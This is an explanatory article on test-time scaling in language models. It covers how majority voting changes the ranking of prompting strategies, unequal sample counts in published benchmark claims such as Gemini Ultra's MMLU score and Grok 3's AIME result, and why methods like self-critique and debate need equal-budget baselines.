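A vote depends on the whole spread of a model's answers, so one prompting method can score higher than another with one response but lower with many. In *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens with six models: Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA-3-8B, GLM-4-9B, Phi-3.5-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. The benchmarks, which total 3,800 questions, were GSM8K, GSM-Hard (a version of GSM8K with larger numbers), MATH-500, and MMLU's high-school biology, chemistry and physics questions.

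The eight prompting strategies differ in what an increase in *N* means.

| Strategy | What the model does | What *N* counts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Answers the bare question | Responses in a vote |
| Chain of thought | Answers after "Let's think step by step" | Responses in a vote |
| Least-to-most | Splits the question into smaller ones and answers them in turn | Responses in a vote |
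| Step-back | Names the principles involved, then solves the problem | Responses in a vote |
| Analogous | Recalls and solves a similar problem first | Responses in a vote |
| Tree of thoughts | Explores several solutions and picks the most promising | Solution paths |
| Self-refine | Answers, criticises the answer and revises it | Rounds of revision |
| Multi-agent debate | Three copies of the model debate an answer | Rounds of debate |

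Liu and colleagues compared the strategies at equal *N* and at equal price, which covers the tokens in prompts and responses. They ran each setting five times and averaged the results. With few samples, one of the more elaborate strategies was sometimes best. As either budget grew, plain chain of thought overtook the others, and at the largest budgets it had the highest average accuracy on all six models.

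#### Easy and hard questions

They explain this partly by classifying questions. For a given model and prompt, a question is easy if the right answer is more probable than any other answer, moderate if it ties for most probable, and hard if some wrong answer is more probable. The same question can be easy with one prompt and hard with another.

Liu and colleagues prove what happens to a vote as *N* increases:

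- On an easy question, its accuracy never falls and approaches 100%.
- On a moderate question, its accuracy never falls and approaches 1/*s*, where *s* is the number of answers tied for most probable.
- On a hard question, its accuracy generally declines and approaches zero.

They illustrate the consequence with two sets of answer probabilities, listing the right answer first. The probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 with least-to-most prompting, and 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 with chain of thought. Least-to-most is ahead by ten points with one response. But the question is hard for least-to-most and easy for chain of thought, so with enough votes least-to-most gets it wrong almost every time, while chain of thought gets it right.

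As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting on a benchmark approaches the share of easy questions plus a fraction of the moderate ones. Liu and colleagues calculated this limit for the five strategies that use voting. Chain of thought had the highest limit on every model, but only by a small margin.

| Model | Chain of thought (%) | Next-best strategy (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
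| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2 | Least-to-most, 87.6 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 71.3 | Least-to-most, 71.0 | 0.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 83.1 | Least-to-most, 82.1 | 1.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.4 | Least-to-most, 80.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 91.3 | Direct, 91.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0 | Direct and least-to-most, 89.9 | 0.1 |

A lead of 0.1 points could easily disappear on a different set of questions. The same strategy came first on all six models, which is better evidence than any single margin. Even so, the evidence that elaborate prompts add little once there are enough votes is stronger than the evidence that chain of thought is the best prompt.

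#### A reversal between one and five samples

The number of samples can also change which of two prompts scores higher on a question that is easy for both. Liu and colleagues give an example from GSM8K with three possible answers. Step-back prompting produces the right answer with probability 0.64 and the two wrong answers with probabilities 0.35 and 0.01. Chain of thought produces the right answer with probability 0.6 and each wrong answer with probability 0.2.

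With three responses, the chance that the vote is right is 3*p*₁² − 2*p*₁³ + 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃, where *p*₁ is the probability of the right answer. The first two terms give the chance that at least two of the three responses are right. The last term is the chance that all three differ and a random choice picks the right one. For step-back prompting the total is 0.7045 + 0.0045 = 0.709, and for chain of thought it is 0.648 + 0.048 = 0.696.

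With five responses, the right answer wins outright if it gets at least three votes. If it gets two, it can at best tie with a wrong answer that also has two.

| Responses | Step-back | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.709 | 0.696 |
| 5, outright wins | 0.749 | 0.683 |
| 5, ties won at random | 0.008 | 0.086 |
| 5, total | 0.757 | 0.769 |

Step-back prompting scores four points higher than chain of thought with one response and just over one point higher with three, but about one point lower with five. Nearly all its wrong responses give the same answer, which makes it harder for the correct answer to win the vote. Chain-of-thought responses are wrong slightly more often, but their errors are split between two answers.

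The reversal at five responses depends on the tie rule. If ties counted as wrong, step-back prompting would still lead, by 74.9% to 68.3%. With many more responses, ties become rare and chain of thought leads under any tie rule, because its right answer is 40 percentage points more probable than its most probable wrong answer, compared with 29 points for step-back. This lead shrinks with still more responses because both prompts approach 100% on this question. Lasting differences between prompts therefore come from questions that are easy with one prompt and hard with the other.

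Liu and colleagues' fourth theorem generalizes the example. It predicts that one prompt will beat another with enough samples if its right answer has a larger margin over the strongest wrong answer and the vote counts for those two answers vary less. The proof treats the two counts as independent, but they aren't, because each response votes for only one answer. The condition is a good guide, but it can be wrong when the two prompts' answer probabilities are nearly the same.

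The condition also doesn't always favour chain of thought. On Qwen2.5-7B, it predicted that chain of thought would end up ahead of step-back prompting on 601 questions and behind it on 416. Liu and colleagues found that the wrong answers under chain of thought were usually spread more evenly than under the other prompts. They speculate that detailed instructions narrow the range of solutions the model tries, which is plausible.

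#### How far the result extends

Chain of thought won at large budgets in about 80% of the individual results. One exception is LLaMA-3-8B on GSM8K, where least-to-most worked best with one response, chain of thought with three to ten, and step-back prompting with 20 to 1,000. Testing only at *N* = 1, *N* = 5 or *N* = 40 would have led to a different recommendation in each case. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, direct prompting worked best for Qwen2.5-7B.

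The experiments also provide less evidence about the three strategies that don't use voting, because Liu and colleagues didn't run them at very large *N*. The cost and length of the text would have become extreme, and earlier work suggested that these strategies would do no better than self-consistency. All six models are also small or inexpensive and date from 2024. A model that already reasons at length without a special prompt may respond differently to these strategies.

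Some of the paper's accuracy figures are upper limits, much like pass@k, because they required knowing the right answers. With ten responses, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 97.4% on GSM8K and from 15.2% to 61.0% on MATH-500 when the researchers used this knowledge to choose the best prompt for each question and stop voting on hard questions. When Qwen2.5-7B chose the prompt itself on GSM8K, it picked chain of thought for 99.7% of questions, and its accuracy was almost the same as with chain of thought alone.

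### Published comparisons with unequal counts

Results tables often place scores from one response next to scores from dozens. Kojima and colleagues tested "Let's think step by step" on Google's PaLM 540B. In their main table, the prompt raised GSM8K accuracy from 12.5% to 43.0%, and adding self-consistency raised it to 70.1%. An appendix gives the sample count as 40. Voting added 27 points, nearly as much as the 30 points from the prompt itself.

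The appendix also lists few-shot chain-of-thought results from earlier papers, so readers can see what happens when the sample counts don't match. SVAMP has arithmetic word problems, and AQUA-RAT has multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot, 1 response (%) | Few-shot, 1 response (%) | Zero-shot, 40 responses (%) | Few-shot, 40 responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.0 | 56.9 | 70.1 | 74.4 |
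| SVAMP | 63.1 | 79.0 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| AQUA-RAT | 36.1 | 35.8 | 46.5 | 48.3 |

With 40 responses each, the few-shot prompt scores higher than the zero-shot prompt on all three benchmarks. But the zero-shot prompt with 40 responses beats the few-shot prompt with one response on all three, by 13 points on GSM8K. Kojima and colleagues labelled the rows that used self-consistency and didn't conclude that the zero-shot prompt is better, but a reader who overlooked the labels could.

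On SVAMP, the zero-shot reasoning prompt scored 63.1% with a single greedy response, the same as asking for the answer directly. Replacing that response with a vote over 40 sampled ones raised the reasoning prompt's score to 80.5%.

#### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

Google made a more prominent unequal comparison when it announced its Gemini models in December 2023. Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives Gemini Ultra's MMLU accuracy as 90.04% and the previous best result as 86.4%, which OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 with a five-shot prompt. Gemini's score came from a procedure that drew 32 chains of thought per question.

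The report's table contains both matched comparisons. With a five-shot prompt, GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7%. With 32 samples, Gemini Ultra led by 90.04% to 87.29%, where the GPT-4 score came from results Google had collected. Which model is ahead therefore depends on the condition, and the 3.6-point lead in the text corresponds to neither one.

Gemini's procedure also differed in how it used the samples. If enough of the 32 responses agreed, the harness used their answer. Otherwise it used a single greedy answer without chain of thought. Google set the agreement threshold on a separate set of questions. An appendix to the report gives Gemini Ultra's score with a plain majority vote over 32 chains of thought as only 85.0%, so most of its gain came from the rule for when to use the vote. Google's claim that Gemini was the first model to exceed human experts on MMLU also depended on this rule,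 since Google put the experts' accuracy at 89.8%.

Press coverage left out much of this. TechSpot's *Google unveils Gemini AI, a direct GPT competitor amid OpenAI's internal strife* repeated the comparison of 90% with 86.4% without mentioning the different conditions. *Google's Multimodal Challenger* rightly called the comparison misleading, but mistook the 32 samples for 32 worked examples in the prompt. The mistake is understandable, since "5-shot" and "CoT@32" look like two values of the same setting, but the 5 is the number of examples in the prompt and the 32 is the number of responses the model generates.

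The report has a similar problem with MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images. The text puts Gemini Ultra more than five points ahead of the previous best model. That gap compares Gemini Ultra's 62.4%, from a vote over 32 responses, with 56.8% from a single response by GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. With a single response, Gemini Ultra scored 59.4%, a lead of 2.6 points. On GSM8K, the text compares Gemini's 94.4% with a previous best of 92% "with the same prompting technique", but the table lists the 94.4% as a vote over 32 responses and the 92.0% as the result of extra training and a five-shot chain-of-thought prompt.

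#### Grok 3 and o3-mini

In February 2025, xAI's announcement of its Grok 3 models led to a public dispute over the same issue. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held a week earlier. It states that this score used "cons@64" (consensus at 64), a majority vote over 64 responses. The announcement's next sentence gives scores on two other benchmarks without making clear whether they also used 64 responses.

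Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) lists the single-response scores from xAI's chart next to the voting scores.

| Model | One response (%) | Vote over 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |

An OpenAI employee objected that xAI had compared its higher, 64-response scores with 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, which was not a 64-response vote. On single responses, both Grok models scored below o3-mini. Voting also reversed the order of xAI's own models, since the mini version was almost five points ahead with one response and 2.5 points behind with 64. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points and the gap between the two Grok models at either sample count is at most about one or two questions.

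In reply, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin argued that OpenAI had published misleading charts of its own, though those had mainly compared OpenAI's models with each other (Tech Edition, 2025). His criticism of OpenAI is fair if its charts mixed sample counts, but it doesn't make xAI's comparison more informative. We can't tell from the figures above which company's model would win with 64 responses each, because o3-mini would presumably have gained from voting too. The right kind of evidence for that question is a chart an independent researcher later compiled, with 64-response votes for nearly every model.

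Unequal sample counts don't always change the ranking. When xAI introduced Grok 4 later in 2025, it reported results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* gives 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on the same problem, and 26.9% for Google's Gemini-Pro, the closest competitor. An ordinary Grok 4 scored 38.6% with tools, which Gemini-Pro had also used. Grok 4 therefore led by 11.7 points without the extra agents and by 17.5 with them.

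## Why a fair comparison needs equal budgets

Unequal sample counts are fairly easy to spot when a table labels one score "1 response" and another "vote over 64". Extra computation is harder to spot when a method uses it on plans, critiques or debates, because the method still returns a single answer. It looks like a cleverer way of asking once, although the model may have written five or ten times as much text.

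### The argument and its premises

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, argued that a method counts as effective only if it beats a baseline with an equivalent budget. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, makes the same argument and tests it with more statistical care. It runs as follows:

1. Extra computation raises accuracy by itself.
2. Elaborate methods spend more computation than a single chain of thought.
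3. A plain baseline, such as a majority vote over independent chains of thought, can spend the same amount.
4. So a gain over a single chain of thought does not show that the method's idea caused it.

A method that beats a single chain may well rest on a good idea, but we can't tell from that comparison.

Mirzaei's measurements of plain voting support the claim that extra computation alone improves accuracy. On 150 GSM8K questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 70.1% with one response to 80.9% with a vote over 16, with the same prompt. The larger Qwen2.5-7B gained only 3.3 points, from 90.1% to 93.4%, so the gain depends a lot on the model.

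Extra computation doesn't always raise accuracy, though. Voting lowers it on questions where the most common answer is wrong, and *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that making a model think for increasingly long can lower it too. The argument for equal budgets only needs extra computation to help on average over the benchmark, but researchers have to check that it does. If most of the questions are hard for the model, a 16-response vote could score below a single response, which would make the vote a weak baseline. It is safer to compare a method with both the vote and a single response.

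Elaborate prompting methods usually use more tokens. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B generated 292 tokens for a single chain of thought. It generated 1,784 for Self-Refine, in which it criticises and rewrites its own answer, and 2,539 for a debate between three copies of itself. But Plan-and-Solve, which only asks the model to make a plan first, used 319, so the ordinary comparison with one chain is already close to fair.

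A researcher can match voting to almost any larger budget by adding responses one at a time. But voting needs final answers that a program can compare, which is the basis of one of the objections below.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a framework for comparing groups of communicating models with single ones, writes the argument as a sum. Let *m* be the method's accuracy, *s* the accuracy of a single response, and *b* the best accuracy that any plain baseline can reach on the method's budget. Then

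*m* − *s* = (*m* − *b*) + (*b* − *s*).

The difference *b* − *s* is the accuracy gained from extra computation without the method, and *m* − *b* is the accuracy the method adds. Nobody knows *b* exactly, so researchers substitute a baseline they have run within the budget. Its true accuracy is at most *b*, so the estimate of what the method adds is, if anything, too high.

In an earlier study by Choi and colleagues, single responses averaged 67.0% across 14 pairs of model and benchmark, and debates between five agents averaged 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. A majority vote over five responses averaged 74.7%. Sampling therefore added 7.6 points, and debating took away 3.1. The five votes were the answers the agents gave before debating, so the debate used more computation than the vote and lowered accuracy.

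Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-read the tables of nine published studies to see how often a multi-agent system's lead depends on the baseline. Five of the studies reported both a single greedy response and a sampled baseline. In 123 of their comparisons the multi-agent system beat the single response, and in 53 of those it did not beat the sampled baseline. This shows that the choice of baseline often decides the result, but it is not an estimate for the whole field, because most of the 53 leads over the single response were small enough to be noise and six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

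### Units of budget

"The same amount" can mean several things.

| Unit | What it counts | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Requests to the model | How long each request and response is |
| Samples | Independent attempts at the question | Critiques, judging and other calls that aren't fresh attempts |
| Generated tokens | Everything the model writes, including critiques and hidden reasoning | Everything it reads |
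| Total tokens | Everything the model reads and writes | That reading usually costs less than writing |
| Price | Input and output tokens, each at the provider's rate | How long the user waits |
| Elapsed time | The wait between question and answer | How much work runs in parallel |

Wang and colleagues calculate the price as *α*₁*n*₁ + *α*₂*n*₂, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of input and output tokens and *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the provider's rates for them. When one request returns several responses, they count the input once. Some researchers count floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps the hardware performs, which lets them compare models of different sizes. PACE also logs calls to outside tools such as compilers, since running a program to check an answer can help as much as another response.

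Published studies measure budgets in different units. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the SELF-POT benchmark, surveys eleven earlier controlled studies and finds budgets measured in samples, calls, tokens, operations and dollars. Only two of the eleven used dollars. Seven used extra calls to select among answers, and five of those seven didn't count the selection calls, so a method could read and judge every candidate without using any of its budget.

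### An example with a self-critique method

Suppose a model answers a question in 300 tokens. A self-critique method then goes through three rounds, each with a 200-token critique and a 300-token rewrite, for a total of 300 + 3 × (200 + 300) = 1,800 generated tokens. That is as many as six plain samples.

Input tokens also count toward the budget. The first call's input is only the question, which is 150 tokens. Each critique call takes the question and the current answer, 450 tokens in total, and each rewrite call also takes the critique, for a total of 650. The input adds up to 150 + 3 × (450 + 650) = 3,450 tokens, and input and output together come to 5,250. A plain sample has 150 tokens of input and 300 of output, 450 in all, so the method uses as many tokens as 11.7 plain samples.

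Yang and colleagues list Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those rates, the method costs 4.98 cents per question and a plain sample costs 0.66 cents.

| Unit | Self-critique | One plain sample | Plain samples for the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 1,800 | 300 | 6 |
| Calls | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Price | 4.98 cents | 0.66 cents | 7.5 |
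| Total tokens, question counted for every sample | 5,250 | 450 | 11.7 |
| Total tokens, question counted once for all samples | 5,250 | 450 | 17 |
| Elapsed time, samples in parallel | Time to write 1,800 tokens | Time to write 300 tokens | As many as the hardware can run |

With enough hardware, a vote over 100 samples takes about as long as a single sample, while each step of the self-critique has to wait for the one before. (This ignores the time the model takes to read its input, which is usually short.)

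The range from 6 to 17 is wide but still useful. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a method shows a gain only if it beats a baseline that uses at least as large a budget, and a baseline that uses no more and scores at least as well rules the gain out. Six plain samples use no more than self-critique does in any row of the table. If a vote over six samples scores as well as self-critique, then self-critique has not shown a gain in any unit. If self-critique beats a vote over 17, it has shown a gain in every unit except elapsed time. The choice of unit matters only for results between these two cases.

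For debates the range is wider, because every agent reads what the others wrote. With *K* agents, *R* rounds, a question of *q* tokens and answers of *ℓ* tokens, a debate in which each agent reads the other agents' latest answers uses

*KR*(*q* + *ℓ*) + (*R* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*ℓ*

tokens in total. With five agents, three rounds and the lengths used above, this is 18,750 tokens, the same as about 42 plain samples. Counting only generated tokens, the debate costs as much as 15.

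### Limits and actual spending

Methods with the same limit can still use different amounts, though many experiments treat their budgets as equal. Yang and colleagues describe the limits in SELF-POT as "maximum allowances, not matched realized costs". SELF-POT allowed two methods up to four times the output of a single answer. In the first, the model wrote three candidates and picked the best, and in the second, it criticised its answer and revised it if necessary. On programming problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost more than four times as much per problem with the first method as with the second (7.7 cents against 1.7 cents).

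Raising a limit may also have little effect if the model doesn't reach it. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) raised the reasoning limit of four models from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Accuracy rose by 0.48 to 2.10 points, and the models used on average 7 to 20% of the higher limit. This doesn't show how much accuracy would improve with eight times as much reasoning, because none of the models came close to that increase.

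#### Hidden reasoning

Researchers can't measure spending from the visible text alone. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the company's models write a few hundred to tens of thousands of hidden reasoning tokens per response, and that OpenAI bills them as output. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, which come to about 3,300 billed tokens, so counting only the visible answer would understate the total by a factor of eleven. The usage record returned with each response gives the correct count. Anthropic's models can return a summary of their reasoning, but according to Anthropic's *extended thinking*, the user pays for the full text.

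The wording of a prompt can also change how much the model reasons. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that Claude decides for each request whether to think and for how long, and that the effort setting is only soft guidance. Adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message encourages it to think more. Two prompts of nearly equal length can therefore have very different budgets, even if each uses one call and produces one visible answer.

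Switching reasoning off doesn't always solve this. Preet and colleagues asked for no reasoning from the August 2025 version of GPT-5, but it still reasoned on 18.2% of questions, using an average of 1,369 tokens each time. They noticed only because they checked the logged token counts.

#### Prompt caching

Providers can store the computation for a prompt and reuse it when a later request begins with the same text. OpenAI discounts this cached input by up to 95%. At Anthropic, reading from the cache costs 90% less than ordinary input and writing to it costs 25% more, according to Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching*. Caching changes a method's price but not its token count, because cached tokens still count as input.

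In the self-critique example, each rewrite could reuse the 450 tokens of question and answer cached during the preceding critique. A 90% discount on those tokens would cut the cost per question from 5.0 to 4.5 cents, before any charge for writing to the cache. The savings could be much larger for methods that reread long documents or debates. However, changing Claude's effort setting between requests invalidates the cache, so a method that writes critiques at high effort and rewrites at low effort would lose the discount each time.

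#### Methods that decide when to stop

With some methods, the budget depends on the model's output. In Reflexion, the model checks its answer, then reflects and tries again only if it judges the answer wrong. In Mirzaei's runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B judged its first answer correct on every question, so Reflexion amounted to one chain of thought and a short check. It did well on GSM8K for the 323 tokens it used, but the result didn't measure the effect of reflection. Qwen2.5-3B judged its first answer correct on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions, so the same code had a very different budget on each benchmark.

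If a method can reflect on its answer and try again, its baseline should use as much compute as the method actually used, and the researcher should report how often the method went past its first attempt. Even when average compute is equal, a method that stops early on easy questions has more left for difficult ones, whereas an ordinary vote over sampled answers uses about the same number of samples on each. If the method wins, the reason could be its reflections or its better allocation of compute. A vote that stops as soon as enough answers agree would be a good additional baseline, because it also uses fewer samples on easy questions.

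### Objections

A hospital or a mathematician may reasonably want the highest possible accuracy no matter how many calls it takes, but that doesn't justify comparing a method with a single response. Someone willing to use seven calls for self-critique could also sample seven answers, or seventy, and take a vote. If the number of calls doesn't matter, each method, including the plain baseline, should run at the budget where it does best.

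A more serious difficulty is that many tasks have no majority answer. Voting doesn't work on ten summaries, for example, because no two will be the same. Mirzaei agrees and adds that self-criticism may well do better on open-ended writing, where there is more to critique than a single number. For free-form output, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends drawing several samples and using one more call to write a final version from all of them, with the same total number of tokens as the method under test. This baseline already combines a model's outputs in a simple way, so it can show whether further rounds of debate add anything, but not whether combining outputs helps at all.

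On programming tasks, the harness can run the candidate programs, which works better than taking a vote. On 500 attempts at programming problems in SELF-POT, choosing the program that passed the most public examples gave 453 correct submissions. Letting the model judge the same candidates gave 376, mostly because the judge often returned no usable choice, and it required a larger budget. For agents that act in the world, resampling may be impossible. An agent that has sent an email can't unsend it and try again, so Yang and colleagues had their agents draft several plans and carry out only one. In such cases the equal-budget baseline is weaker and less natural, and the argument for equal budgets is somewhat weaker too.

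Another objection is that the gains from voting level off, while other methods may keep improving. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once sampling has solved the easy problems, each further problem often takes exponentially more computation. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, report that simple configurations reach a ceiling that others can exceed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 with tree of thoughts clearly beat voting at an arithmetic puzzle, even after accounting for the budget tree of thoughts used.

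But these wins were measured at equal budgets, so they hardly count against using them. They do show that a single budget isn't enough. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that the accuracy curves of different models cross as the token budget grows, which reverses their ranking. Curves for prompting methods can cross in the same way, and a comparison at 2,000 tokens would miss a crossing at 10,000.

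It is also true that a thousand tokens in one long chain are not worth the same as a thousand tokens in several short ones. The evidence on which is better is mixed:

- *The Sequential Edge* (2025) compared repeated refinement with parallel voting on graduate-level science questions. With budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, refinement was ahead by 6.6 to 8.9 points.
- *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested tasks with many dependent steps and found that voting could not match a chain of thought with the same number of tokens. The votes were over answers without reasoning, so this was a weaker baseline than a vote over chains of thought.
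- *Does Thinking More always Help?* found the opposite at 16,000 tokens, where parallel chains gave about 22% more accuracy than repeatedly telling the model to wait and think more.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments used quite different sequential methods and tasks. An equal-budget comparison measures which way of using tokens works better, without assuming that all tokens are equally useful. The objection does show that voting shouldn't be the only baseline for a long sequential method. If self-critique beats a vote, one long chain of thought might also beat the vote, which would mean that the critiques didn't cause the gain.

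Theory can't replace these measurements. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. If agents compute their messages *M* from a context *C*, the messages can't contain more information about the right answer *Y* than the context does, or *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*). An ideal single model that sees all of *C* could therefore do at least as well, but a real model might overlook a fact in a long document and notice it in a short message. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi similarly argues that agents who all see the same question can't add information by talking, but that this doesn't settle whether debate or voting is more accurate at equal budgets. If each agent has a different part of the evidence, communication can add information.

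The objection that no unit of budget is neutral is correct. Even when budgets are measured in money, which option is cheaper can depend on the time of day. On SELF-POT's mathematics problems, a vote over three responses from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 50 of 60 right and cost 14.4 cents per problem at the provider's peak rate. A single response from Claude Opus 5.5 got 57 right and cost 10.3 cents per problem. Off-peak, the DeepSeek vote cost only 7.2 cents, less than the Claude response.

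This is a reason to record several units, and to choose the main one before seeing the results. It also helps to choose a unit that favours the method one expects to lose. Mirzaei counts generated tokens partly because this makes self-critique and debate appear to use as few resources as possible. When such a method still loses to voting, also counting its input or its delay could only strengthen the case against it.

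### Which method to use, and what caused the gain

Much of the disagreement about equal budgets comes from mixing up two questions. Users want to know which method to use, while researchers who propose a method usually want to know whether its idea caused the gain. These questions can have different answers and can require different comparisons.

| Question | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Which method should I use? | Every available combination of model and method, at its actual accuracy, price and delay |
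| Did the method add anything beyond extra computation? | The same model with plain baselines that spend at least as much |
| Did the content of the critiques or messages matter? | The same method with irrelevant text in their place |

Users don't need equal budgets to choose a method. They can plot accuracy against cost and pick the best point they can afford, which may involve a different model. In SELF-POT, GLM-5 solved 66 of 100 programming problems with one attempt, and 81 when it wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more public examples. The two programs cost 21.2 cents per problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 with one attempt for 1.3 cents, so a user should choose it even though the second attempt helped GLM-5.

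If a product has self-critique built in but not voting, using self-critique may be sensible even if its whole gain comes from extra computation, because the user still gets more right answers.

A researcher comparing prompting methods has to use the same model throughout and give the baseline at least as large a budget as the method being tested. Equal budgets rule out only the explanation that the method scored higher because it had a larger budget. Its prompt may also have happened to suit the extraction rule, or seeing any second text may make the model reconsider. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this last possibility by replacing the messages in a debate with messages about unrelated questions, cut or repeated to the same number of characters. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the real debate scored 56.7% and the debate with irrelevant messages scored 55.0%, using almost the same number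 of tokens. With 250 questions, a gap of 1.7 points is too small to show that what the agents told each other made any difference.

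## What experiments at equal cost found

In the first equal-budget experiments, a majority vote usually matched or beat more elaborate methods. Several later experiments found exceptions. Most of the evidence comes from small or older models answering questions with short, checkable answers.

### The first tests

In self-correction, a model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again. Early papers reported large gains, but *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of them depended on knowing the correct answers. The software prompted the model again only if its answer didn't match the reference. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

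Random guessing would have produced most of the second gain. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If a model is told each time its answer is wrong and guesses among the remaining options, up to twice, it will correct half of its wrong answers on average (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2). That alone would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

Self-correction without the reference answers lowered accuracy. After two rounds, GPT-3.5 fell to 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on 200 GSM8K questions. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Two rounds of self-correction were therefore less accurate than a single response, even though they took five calls instead of one.

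Debate beat a single response, so it needed to be compared with a baseline that used the same number of responses. The original experiment compared three debating agents with a vote over three responses, on 100 questions. But three agents write six responses by the end of the first round of discussion and nine by the end of the second. Huang and colleagues reran the experiment with the original prompts and GPT-3.5 on the whole GSM8K test set.

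| Responses per question | Debate (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

The nine-response debate scores half a point higher than a vote over three responses but 5.2 points lower than a vote over nine. Comparing the methods by number of responses favours debate, because the count leaves out the extra computation its agents use to read each other's answers.

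Huang and colleagues found another problem that equal budgets wouldn't have fixed. In one published test of Self-Refine, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly include the requirement to use all of them, but the feedback prompt included a question about missing words. When Huang and colleagues reran the test, self-correction with seven calls raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full instruction in the first prompt, a single call reached 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

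#### Repairing code

Self-correction is more likely to work on code, because a failed test gives the model new information. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) had models write programs, run them on tests, explain the failures and write repaired versions. In the baseline, models wrote only fresh programs, as many as the repair method's first attempts and repairs combined. A problem counted as solved if any program passed all the tests, which is reasonable here because the user has the tests too.

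Whether repairing programs beat writing new ones depended on how the budget was split between first attempts and repairs. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of Python exercises, GPT-4's pass rate when it wrote ten programs and repaired each one once was 1.05 times its pass rate when it wrote 20 new programs without repair. When it wrote two programs and repaired each one ten times, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 new programs. A larger set of first attempts is more likely to include one that is nearly right.

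Repair also depended on the quality of the explanations. When human programmers instead of GPT-4 explained the failures, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

Repair seems to help later models more. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), repair matched or beat the pass rate of fresh attempts on three of the four models, all but the smallest (8 billion parameters), and used 11 to 54% fewer tokens on all four. With a 70-billion-parameter model, repair's pass rate was 2.4 points higher with less than half the tokens. Some of the saving may come from stopping repair as soon as a program passes. Fresh sampling could stop then too, but the study scored it with pass@k, which needs a fixed number of samples per problem.

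#### Seven strategies on one budget

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared a vote over chains of thought with debate, Reflexion, Plan-and-Solve, least-to-most, tree of thoughts and progressive-hint prompting, which gives the model its earlier answers as hints. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. The main datasets were GSM8K, MATH, CommonSenseQA, TheoremQA (university-level mathematics) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). Every method had the same limit of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, which allowed a vote over 20 responses, a debate between six agents over three rounds (18 calls), or ten Reflexion attempts with nine reflections (19 calls).

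Voting beat debate and Reflexion on every dataset except HotpotQA, where it did about as well. With voting, Plan-and-Solve did better than chain of thought on HotpotQA, and a prompt other than chain of thought also did better on some other combinations of model and dataset. These results compare prompts used with voting, so they aren't evidence against voting.

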